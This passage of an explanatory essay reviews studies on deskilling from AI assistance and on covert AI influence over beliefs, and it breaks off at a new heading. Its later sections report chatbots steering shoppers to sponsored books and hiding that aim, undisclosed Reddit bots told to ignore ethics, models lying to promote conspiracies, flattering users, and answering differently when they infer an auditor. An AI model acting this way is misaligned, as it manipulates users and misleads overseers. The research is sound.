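In the first of three experiments by Liu and colleagues, people in the US solved 15 fraction problems online. Some could use GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test.

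| Final three problems | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

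The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. If those 43 people had solved about 10 per cent of the final problems, including them would have closed the gap. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

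Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. This is probably because the people without AI got better, having just worked through a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. It's unlikely that anyone forgot how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour.

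How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they went on to solve 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent among people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who had access to it but said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, far more than the group without AI, although neither had any help. Some of the differences must therefore reflect what kind of person made each choice. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, too few to measure ability well.

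Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found weaker evidence of the same effect. They asked 124 US graduates to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three conditions, then worked alone again. In two of the conditions, people could ask for the correct position of a randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request took away 0.1 points in one condition and 0.18 in the other.

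| Condition | Increase in correct placements per minute | Average time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive AI | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap AI | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved, so the puzzles provide no evidence of a lost skill. People with cheap AI may have improved less than people with no AI, but the difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Final accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who had used cheap AI were slower.

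How long people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. As with the hints, this may partly reflect which people chose to keep trying. Wu and colleagues also found that the scores people achieved with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. Users who judge their own ability from work done with an assistant are likely to overestimate what they can do alone.

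A field experiment in schools found a larger effect. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) report in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that students with unrestricted access did about 48 per cent better than students without AI during practice, but scored 17 per cent below them in a closed-book exam. Students who used a version with guardrails did even better during practice, and did not do significantly worse than students without AI in the exam.

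This experiment is probably the most useful, because the students were learning real school material and the exam mattered beyond the study. The result is best understood as a failure to acquire a skill. The students seem to have learned less from their practice, although their practice scores suggested they had learned more.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Their assistant was also unusually tempting to rely on, because it had every answer ready and participants earned nothing for solving problems correctly on their own.

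### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the tool marks possible growths on the screen. Once introduced, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

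Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence about AI risks, describes this as a fall of 6 per cent, but relative to the original rate it is about 21 per cent.

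Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors had kept their skill but were not fully using it.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good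 result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. In earlier trials, such tools had raised detection by about 8 points on average. Something other than AI may therefore have lowered detection in both kinds of examination. Alternatively, deskilling may have been so strong that the AI only partly compensated for it, or the difference between the two rates could be chance. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped to settle this.

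A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
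|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, the result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. But AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors did find more with AI, but their result is less certain because three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after it was removed.

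The Norwegian doctors also lost the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Doctors who expect the tool back soon may pay less attention when working without it. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at a centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to cause a decline, although the study covered a single centre and was not randomised.

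*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Given the results from Norway and Japan, the case for a general loss of skill among these doctors is weak. Some doctors may still do worse under particular conditions, such as a heavy workload.

### Surveys of critical thinking

News reports often cite surveys as proof that AI weakens people's thinking. In a study of 666 people, Michael Gerlich found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on a critical thinking scale, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a self-assessment. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed people who use generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported thinking less critically about it.

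Both surveys measured AI use and thinking at the same time, so they can't show which came first. People who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more because of it. Something else may also affect both. In an invented example, 200 people take a reasoning test on which AI use has no effect at all:

| | Heavy AI users | Light AI users | Score of everyone in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy people | 80 | 20 | 50 |
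| People with more time | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Average score | 54 | 66 | |

Heavy users score 12 points lower on average only because more of them are busy. A researcher who recorded how busy people were could correct for this, but there may always be another unmeasured cause. Gerlich also found that cognitive offloading statistically accounts for the link between AI use and lower scores. That would fit if AI causes offloading and offloading weakens thinking, but it would also fit if people who dislike mental effort offload more, use more AI and score lower.

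Another limit of the survey is that Lee and colleagues asked about effort, not ability. Someone who thinks less about a routine email because AI wrote it may be saving their attention for something harder. Only a test of what they can do without AI could show whether they have lost any ability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that relying on AI for mental tasks may weaken critical thinking and memory in some contexts, but that the research is at an early stage. It notes that long-term studies are lacking and that a temporary adjustment is hard to distinguish from a lasting change. Experiments published since then add to the evidence that AI help can lower performance immediately afterwards, but the Norwegian trial weakens the evidence from colonoscopy. Neither the experiments nor the trial provides the missing long-term evidence.

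### A model of the long run

Without that evidence, Jolakoski and colleagues used a mathematical model to explore what might happen over decades. It describes a person by two quantities: X, the ability to reason in new situations, and Y, accumulated knowledge. Without AI, they change at these rates:

dX/dt = μ_x + β_x·X + γ_xy·Y
dY/dt = μ_y + β_y·Y + γ_yx·X

The μ terms are constant inputs. The β terms are negative and keep each ability from growing without limit. The γ terms are positive, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge helps them reason. AI changes the β and γ terms, and changes them more as it becomes more capable relative to people.

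In one scenario, AI weakens reasoning by an amount n but increases how much knowledge reasoning produces by an amount p, both measured relative to the original terms. If p is smaller than n, people end up knowing less and reasoning less well. If p is more than about 1.9 times n, they know more and reason better. In between, they know more but reason less well. These boundaries do not depend on how capable the AI is.

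The model relies on strong assumptions. It puts human and machine ability on a single scale, treats everyone as alike and uses illustrative figures for normal ageing. Most importantly, nobody has measured n and p, so Jolakoski and colleagues chose their values. The model can therefore show how a benefit and a harm might combine, but it can't predict which will be larger.

### Noticing one's own biases

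None of the studies above measures whether people become worse at noticing their own biases after long use of an assistant. The closest evidence is about false news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed their answers with an AI, and then judged new items alone. With the AI's help they did 21 per cent better on average, but by the fourth week they did 15.3 per cent worse on their own than at the start.

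This result is worrying, because we might expect people to learn something from talking to the AI about their judgements. But the study was small, and people may have grown tired of the task after a month. Spotting a fake headline is also different from spotting a bias in oneself, where the person has a reason to want the biased answer. On biases themselves, BIT found no lasting benefit or harm after a single session with its chatbot.

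Research on deskilling is scarce where AI developers are most likely to see it. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about deskilling. Their search did not cover medical journals or the main conference on human-computer interaction, which have published some of the work described here.

Researchers could directly test whether using a bias-correcting assistant leaves people more biased, less aware of their biases, or both. They would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group for several months, take it away, and then measure the biases in both halves. They would also ask people how far each bias had swayed them, as Morris and colleagues did.

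People who rely on an assistant to correct their biases may have less skill to lose than the colonoscopy doctors did. The doctors had spent years learning to find adenomas, whereas most people have never learned to correct for sunk costs and are only partly aware of their own biases. Someone who has always kept bookings because they were paid for can't lose a habit of questioning that choice. For most users, the greater risk is probably that they never develop the habit. This risk is largest for young people, who would otherwise learn from their own early mistakes.

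Even so, there is a strong argument that losing this ability would be worse than losing most others, because people also need it to check the assistant. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice on 10 of 100 decisions. A user who recognises six of the ten mistakes is left with four. If the user's judgement weakens and they recognise only one, they are left with nine, even though the assistant is no worse. By contrast, a driver who forgets how to read a map can still see that the satnav has brought them to the wrong town.

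The loss would also be hard to notice. People who become worse at spotting their own errors will find fewer of them, and may conclude that their reasoning has improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a version of this concern for whole institutions, where weaker human judgement makes AI in critical sectors harder to oversee, but it calls such effects highly speculative.

One objection is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone who can add can see that 10 cents is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, even if they could not have found the right one. The volunteer might likewise recognise a good explanation of sunk costs that they would never have thought of. This is true of many problems, but it makes willingness to check more important. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the report describes, participants were less likely to correct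 an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If easy help also makes people give up sooner, they may stop checking long before they lose the ability to do it.

Another objection is that people don't have to check the assistant alone. They can ask a friend, consult a different system or keep a record of how the assistant's advice turned out. These checks would help, provided people remember to use them and the second opinion doesn't share the assistant's mistakes.

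### The comparison with calculators and navigation

People have given up skills to machines before. Many adults would struggle to do long division on paper or find their way across an unfamiliar city without a phone, and few regret it. Calculators and satnavs free up time for more useful things. If an assistant can compare options without being swayed by sunk costs, perhaps nobody needs to learn that skill either.

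This is a good reply when certain conditions hold:

- The tool is reliable, especially on the problems where its users would go wrong.
- Its mistakes soon become obvious.
- It is available whenever people need it, or they can manage without it for a while.
- People know when to use it.
- They don't need the skill in order to learn something more important.

A calculator meets nearly all of these conditions. It gives the same total whatever its user hopes for, and its user knows when there is a sum to do. It less clearly meets the last condition. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but pupils who don't understand fractions will have trouble with algebra. Schools can address this by teaching arithmetic before they allow calculators. A satnav is less reliable than a calculator, but drivers usually discover its mistakes within the hour.

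An assistant that corrects biases meets the conditions less well. It may share the user's bias or tend to agree with whatever the user says, and the volunteer will never find out how the meeting would have gone in the other room. Knowing when to use the assistant is an even greater problem. People rarely feel biased when they are, so the volunteer who thinks it would be a waste to leave the hotel sees no reason to ask for help. An assistant that monitored every decision could warn its user unprompted, but it would also raise more false alarms, and the user would need good judgement to dismiss them.

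For some biases, relying on an assistant is much like relying on a calculator. If an assistant finds from someone's calendar that their projects usually take twice as long as planned, the correction is simple arithmetic, and the person can soon check it against their next project. The comparison fails for a decision such as whether to leave a job, because the right answer depends on what the person wants and they may never learn whether the advice was good.

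## Changes of belief that people do not notice

An assistant can change what people think without their noticing. By contrast, someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice knows that they took advice, though they may never learn whether it was good. Even an accurate assistant can change beliefs unnoticed, so making assistants more reliable would not remove the risk. Researchers have measured changes in belief in writing, conversation, shopping and online debate, but they have not always asked people whether they noticed.

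### What makes influence covert

Covert influence affects a person's beliefs or choices without the person recognising it as influence. In open persuasion, people know that someone is arguing for a position and can argue back. The AI dialogues about conspiracy theories studied in *Just the Facts* (2026) are an example of open persuasion. After the dialogue, 584 people whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them, and their answers supported the view that evidence and reasoning had changed their minds. Some of these explanations may be rationalisations, but everyone who gave one knew that the AI had argued for a position.

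Covert influence also differs from error. An assistant can openly recommend the wrong room, or covertly steer the volunteer towards the right one by describing the hotel a little less warmly. Steering towards the better room is still a problem, because the volunteer gets no chance to object that the invitations have already gone out.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "latent persuasion" for cases where a language model produces some opinions more often than others and its users drift towards them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the model may have acquired those opinions by accident and its developers may not know about them.

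People can fail to notice that the assistant leans one way, that their own view has changed, or that the assistant contributed to the change. Most studies test for only one of these, so a study can show that beliefs shifted without establishing that the shift went unnoticed.

### The same knowledge corrects and exploits a bias

Suppose a buyer thinks a used bicycle is worth £100, but any price they hear pulls their estimate a quarter of the way towards it:

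estimate = 0.75 × own view + 0.25 × price heard

A seller who knows this can raise the buyer's estimate to £125 by naming a price of £200. An assistant with the same knowledge can work backwards from the £200 and the £125 to the buyer's original estimate of £100. Likewise, an assistant can use the fact that the volunteer hates waste to ask which room they would choose if both had been free, while the hotel's booking system can use it to mention the £300 in every reminder.

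Exploiting a bias is easier than correcting it. Correcting it requires knowing what the person would conclude without the bias, which nobody can infer from choices alone without making assumptions about what the person wants. Exploiting it only requires predicting which message will produce the desired choice, and a manipulator can find that out by trying several. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a model could predict people's moves well while being almost useless for working out their goals, which would seriously limit its use for correcting bias but hardly affect its use for manipulation.

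In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, then argued either against it or for it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of the model without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. With the standard GPT-4o and 814 other people, the changes were 12.9 and 11.9 points, respectively.

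People rated the two sides as about equally biased, and they thought the model promoting the theory had the better arguments. Truth had some advantage, as 16 per cent of people in the first experiment moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, so developers can restrict this use and still let models argue against them.

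*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* describes a much simpler tool, software that estimates the emotions of people in videos. When the researchers made its estimates more positive or more negative, viewers' impressions of those people shifted in the same direction. The researchers point out that such a system could also either harm its users or support them.

### Suggestions while writing

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions that made it argue for one side. The instructions did not mention changing the writer's mind.

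People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each assistant also shifted its users' opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

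The survey measured awareness by asking whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 per cent of people noticed the slant when the assistant shared their view, compared with 30 per cent when it opposed their view. In the first group, 34 per cent agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking, compared with about 20 per cent in the second. The question about balance is imprecise because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and some people who agreed may have noticed the slant.

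The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, and the assistant affected these recollections too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. This may help to explain why so few people noticed a change, since someone who remembers their old opinion as closer to their new one will see less change between them.

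In newer experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately slanted autocomplete suggestions on several disputed issues, including the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). They also moved among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested text, so the effect can't come only from people defending words they had lazily accepted. Most participants again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to The Transmitter.

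Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that people's attitudes shifted even when they were warned, before or after the task, that the AI was biased. That seems to conflict with *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the experiment in which ChatGPT became less persuasive about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an argument from a speaker they distrust, but don't feel that anyone is arguing with them when they are finishing their own sentence.

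In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memory. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused to think. Many writers then stopped working out what they thought and did the easier task of checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions on fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, even though they had no control over which ideas they saw.

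Some people did notice the slant, and one complained that the assistant seemed to have an agenda. But even people who argued against its suggestions were writing about topics it had chosen.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer typed something about it themselves were 1.65 times as high. Part of this link probably runs the other way, because the model continued whatever the writer had begun, so anyone who mentioned loneliness would tend to get suggestions about it. But that can't explain why essays written with the critical assistant dwelt more on addiction and bullying than essays written alone, because writers were assigned at random.

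### A conversation with no instruction to persuade

The writing studies used models that researchers had slanted on purpose. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested in *The AI's Poker Face* whether a model can shift opinions without such slanting. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded a short statement of their views.

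| Position the researchers gave the model | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

GPT-4o was never instructed to persuade anyone, yet even with no assigned position it shifted people's views by an average of just under 4 per cent of the scale. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a leaning the model acquired in training. It also argued better on that side, offering evidence in 98 per cent of the conversations where it held that feminism has not gone far enough and in 88 per cent of those where it took the opposite position. It hedged and changed the subject more when arguing the opposite position.

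Their explanation is plausible, but the control group is a weak comparison. Discussing feminism for ten minutes may bring up thoughts that making a short recording does not, whatever the other speaker's leaning. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be scarcer than good arguments for the other side. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

The study also can't show that the influence was covert, because the researchers asked participants how persuasive the conversation had been but not whether they thought their own opinion had changed. These ratings did not differ clearly between the three conditions, although the shifts in opinion did. Flattering, validating replies were almost universal. They made a conversation feel more persuasive but had no detectable link with how far opinions moved. People's sense of how persuasive an assistant is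 may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on them. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long the shift lasted.

### Shopping advice from a paid adviser

An assistant with a commercial motive can be much more effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

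| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have produced about 20 per cent. After the task, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, 22.3 per cent of people reported a bias. This fell to 14.6 per cent when it also tried to hide its aim. The five models were about equally persuasive.

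The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, which is not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so they don't show that labels are useless. The labelled version was tested in the second experiment, a few weeks after the first, so people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The low detection score with labels is also hard to interpret, because someone who has read a warning and seen a label may regard the promotion as ordinary advertising and say they noticed no bias.

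The stakes were low. Only about a third of people in each condition wanted to keep their book when they could have a dollar instead, so most had no strong preference for the chatbot to overcome. When people learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. The experiments measured a single session, and people might be more careful with an expensive purchase.

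The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise did not predict which shoppers would choose one. The best predictor was how often the model attached caveats and warnings to the other books. In the unlabelled version, the models did so 55 percentage points more often for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the caveats may not have caused the choices. The tactic still matters for an assistant that corrects reasoning, because good correction also involves caveats, and a shopper who receives a reasonable warning about one book has no reason to suspect that another deserved the same warning.

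### Undisclosed agents on a forum

People in the shopping experiments at least knew they were talking to a machine. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts, without telling users, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They designed the accounts to change minds and instructed at least some of them to disregard ethical concerns.

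*How Far Did They Go?* analyses the 1,532 comments that these accounts posted. Two-thirds of them referred to the other person's identity or claimed one for the AI, such as trauma counsellor or immigrant. A language model labelled each comment for reasoning that invites a biased judgement:

| Type of reasoning | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Vivid examples stand in for how common something is | 43.8% |
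| Resemblance to a stereotype stands in for probability | 40.5% |
| An easier question replaces the hard one | 40.4% |
| More certainty than the evidence supports | 27.2% |
| Dismissal of contrary evidence (confirmation bias) | 24.4% |
| A few cases support a general claim | 20.4% |
| Emotion replaces analysis | 19.8% |
| Neglect of known base rates | 1.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, which lists confirmation bias first, "the large majority" of comments contained such cues. A comment can contain several types, so the total may be that high, but each type appeared in fewer than half of the comments, and confirmation bias was the fifth most common. The analysis has no figures for these biases in comments by people, who also use vivid examples when they debate, so the table does not show that the AI relied on biases unusually often. It also does not show that the biases changed anyone's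 mind.

Users of the forum can publicly credit a comment that changed their view, and the AI accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 such credits each. Users who gave a credit knew that their view had changed and which argument had changed it, but not that the personal experience behind the argument was invented. People can therefore notice a change in their beliefs without knowing the facts they would need to judge its source. No survey recorded how many users suspected an AI, and the credits do not show how long the new views lasted.

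The experiment caused outrage when the forum's moderators disclosed it. Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented, that undisclosed automation broke the forum's rules, that the accounts had impersonated people with traumatic histories, and that software had inferred users' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' draft paper is no longer public, which leaves its claims about persuasion in doubt.

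### Accurate corrections that mislead

An assistant can mislead people without inventing anything, simply by correcting one side more than the other. Suppose a reader is weighing two sides of a debate, and each offers 20 arguments, half of them flawed:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed arguments | 10 | 10 |
| Flaws the assistant points out | 9 | 5 |
| Flawed arguments that survive | 1 | 5 |
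| Arguments still standing | 11 | 15 |

Every flag is correct, so precision is 100 per cent on both sides, but recall is 90 per cent on side A and 50 per cent on side B. The two sides are equally good, but a reader who trusts the assistant will think that B has the stronger case, by 15 arguments to 11, and that A's supporters reason more carelessly, by nine mistakes to five.

A reader who knew both recall rates could correct the distortion, since 9 flags at 90% recall and 5 flags at 50% recall both imply 10 flaws. But working out recall requires counting the flaws that the assistant did not mention, which the reader is least likely to know about. Checking the flags one by one will not help, because they are all accurate.

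Even with a complete list of the flaws, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the assistant was slanted. An even-handed assistant that pointed out 14 of the 20 flaws at random would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. A single debate is therefore weak evidence of a slant, and an auditor would need many debates with known flaws on both sides.

People are not good at allowing for evidence they haven't seen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which people tried to find the rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6. Those who suspected "increasing even numbers" tested triples like 8-10-12. These fitted, so they became surer of their guess. The real rule was any increasing numbers, which they could have learned only by testing a triple that broke their own rule. They had treated a one-sided sample as representative.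 An assistant that corrects people selectively also gives them a one-sided sample, which it has selected for them.

No experiment appears to have tested selective correction directly, by having an assistant flag real flaws unevenly and measuring what readers then believe. The closest evidence comes from the third experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by 4.55 points. This rise was well below the 11.9 points in the previous experiment, but it shows that mostly accurate claims can lead people towards a belief that is usually false. The experiment wasn't a pure test of selective truth, because the model still made roughly seven false claims per ten conversations, or 5.9 per cent of its checkable claims.

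Two further results suggest that models can treat people unevenly according to their views. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested how often models adopted a position after a user had defended it. They adopted conservative positions 37.0 per cent of the time when the user argued from the left, and 10.8 per cent when the user argued from the radical right. The users gave different reasons, so some of this gap may reflect the quality of their arguments. In the voice study, when GPT-4o held that feminism has gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 91.7 per cent of the people who agreed with it and 24.5 per cent of those who did not.

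Auditors have begun to look for this kind of behaviour. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists "asymmetric skepticism" as a manipulative technique. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses model judges to flag answers that omit one side's facts or hedge more about one side than the other. These methods measure the answers, not their effect on readers.

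The result of an audit may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave the Democrat-preferred answer 75 per cent of the time by default, 87 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and 19 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. An assistant could therefore look slanted to an auditor and behave differently with a particular user.

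A detector can also correct one side of a debate more than the other without having a political leaning. The language models that looked for bias triggers in news articles over-reported alarming wording and missed most cases of hindsight. If one side tends to use alarming language and the other tends to claim that the outcome was always obvious, such a detector would mostly correct the first. The volunteer might have the same problem with an assistant that is good at spotting sunk costs but poor at spotting wishful thinking. It would challenge sunk-cost reasons for keeping the hotel, but not the hope that the library's new room will be ready in time.

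### Reasons to think the danger is limited

Several of these effects are small. The shift in the voice study was about a third of a point on an 11-point scale, and the effect found by Jakesch and colleagues is small by the usual standards of psychology. People also resist the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who saw a biased AI disagree with their verdict on a set of faces changed it only 33 per cent of the time.

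In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they held a belief before and after reading an AI message. A surprisingly large number of these ratings moved away from the AI's position, often because people had misunderstood which side it was on. The experiment also gives a reason not to dismiss small effects. Very confident messages changed how strongly people held a belief but caused fewer of them to switch sides. Someone who goes from 60 to 75 per cent sure still gives the same answer, and so has less reason to notice the change.

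The effects may also fade. The main experiments on writing, conversation and shopping measured people within a single session. The best evidence of lasting change comes from open persuasion, where talking to GPT-4 reduced conspiracy beliefs for at least two months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes follow-up research suggesting that this worked mainly because the AI could cite relevant facts. A drift in opinion that came with no memorable facts might fade sooner, or it might last longer because the person thinks of the new opinion as their own and sees no reason to re-examine it. Finding out would require contacting people again after weeks or months.

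Correcting people afterwards can work very well. Costello and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the AI had misled them, and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, telling people about the bias did not reverse the shift. This may be because specific facts can rebut a false claim, whereas a general warning gives people nothing specific to reconsider. If so, selective correction would be among the hardest kinds of influence to undo, since it involves no false claims.

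Finally, human advisers are not neutral either. A friend who prefers the library will mention its parking first, and a shop assistant on commission has the same motive as the sponsored chatbot. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) cites earlier work in which an AI was about as persuasive as a human peer. None of the experiments by Jakesch, Frantzi, Salvi and their colleagues included a human adviser with the same slant as the AI, so they can't show that an AI adviser is worse.

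The comparison with a friend is fair for a single conversation but less so for a population, because a widely used assistant could slightly influence thousands of clubs in the same direction. Together, these changes could leave the hotel empty, even if each was too small for the club to notice.

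## Ways to correct reasoning that leave the judgement with the person

If the volunteer moves the meeting because an assistant described the hotel less warmly, the club may get the better room, but the assistant has made the judgement. Before chatbots existed, philosophers and psychologists were already debating whether that matters when the result is good, and their answers suggest different kinds of assistant. Researchers have since tested several designs meant to leave the decision with the user, and most of them take time or effort, or reduce goodwill.

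### Correcting people without asking them

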